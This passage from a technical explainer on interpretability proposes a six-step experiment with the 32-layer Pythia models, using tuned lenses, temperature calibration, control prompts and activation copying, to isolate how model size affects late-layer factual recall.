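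- A lens may read one model more accurately than the other.

Developers also sometimes train a small model to imitate a larger one. This makes the two more alike than separately trained models would be, so Csordás and colleagues recommend models trained independently of each other. Two models of the same size can also differ just because their training started from different random weights.

Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, avoids several of these problems. Models of all sizes use the same tokenizer, were trained on the same text in the same order, and had no post-training. EleutherAI also published copies of each model from many points in training, so researchers can check when a difference between sizes appears.

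Some pairs of Pythia models also help to separate the effects of depth and width. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers, but their vectors have 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions, respectively. The 1B and 1.4B models both use vectors with 2,048 dimensions, but they have 16 and 24 layers.

The Pythia models differ in more than size. The larger ones were trained with lower learning rates. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter, with 25 for the 12B model and about 4,300 for the 70M model. Pythia models are also weak by current standards, which limits the factual questions that both models in a pair can answer.

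### A test that would isolate size

A better test could use the two 32-layer Pythia models and prompts about capitals, which both models mostly know. It would have six steps:

1. Choose facts whose answers are a single token and which both models answer correctly in several wordings. Keep other wordings for the measurements. Otherwise the test may favour facts on which the small model happened to do well.
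2. Fit a tuned lens to each model with the same text and the same amount of training. Check on unrelated text that both lenses predict their model's output about equally well at each relative depth, and repeat the analysis with the logit lens.
3. Fit one temperature $T$ to each model's final output, using the same separate set of factual questions, including ones that the models get wrong. This makes the two confidence scales comparable. Simply forcing both models to have the same average confidence could remove a real difference in knowledge.
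4. At every layer, measure how far the correct answer is ahead of a plausible wrong one, such as "Vienna", and record the increase over the last quarter of the layers:
$$D^{\ell} = \frac{z^{\ell}_{\mathrm{Budapest}} - z^{\ell}_{\mathrm{Vienna}}}{T}, \qquad G = D^{L} - D^{0.75L}$$
5. Repeat this with control prompts that need no factual knowledge but have the same answer, such as "The password is Budapest. The password is". Choose controls that the small model finds about as easy as the factual prompts.
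6. Copy the last token's vector from "The capital of Austria is" into the Hungary prompt, one layer at a time. Record the depth from which this makes each model answer "Vienna".

The effect of size on facts is the large model's extra gain on factual prompts minus its extra gain on the controls:

$$E = \left(G_{\mathrm{large}}^{\mathrm{fact}} - G_{\mathrm{small}}^{\mathrm{fact}}\right) - \left(G_{\mathrm{large}}^{\mathrm{control}} - G_{\mathrm{small}}^{\mathrm{control}}\right)$$

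Suppose the late gain on facts is 2.0 in the small model and 3.1 in the large one, while on the controls, where the model only has to repeat a word, it is 1.8 and 2.6. The large model's gain is 1.1 higher on facts and 0.8 higher on the controls, which leaves only 0.3 that is specific to facts.

The copying step helps to interpret that remainder without a lens. If the copied vector starts to change the answer at about 60% of the depth in both models, the information that determines the answer has reached the last token by that point. In that case, a larger gain in the last quarter would mean that the large model expresses the fact more strongly there, after retrieving it earlier. If the copied vector takes effect only in the last quarter of the large model but earlier in the small one, retrieval has moved to later layers. Running the test on several models of each size, trained from different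 random starting weights, would show whether either difference is larger than the variation between training runs.
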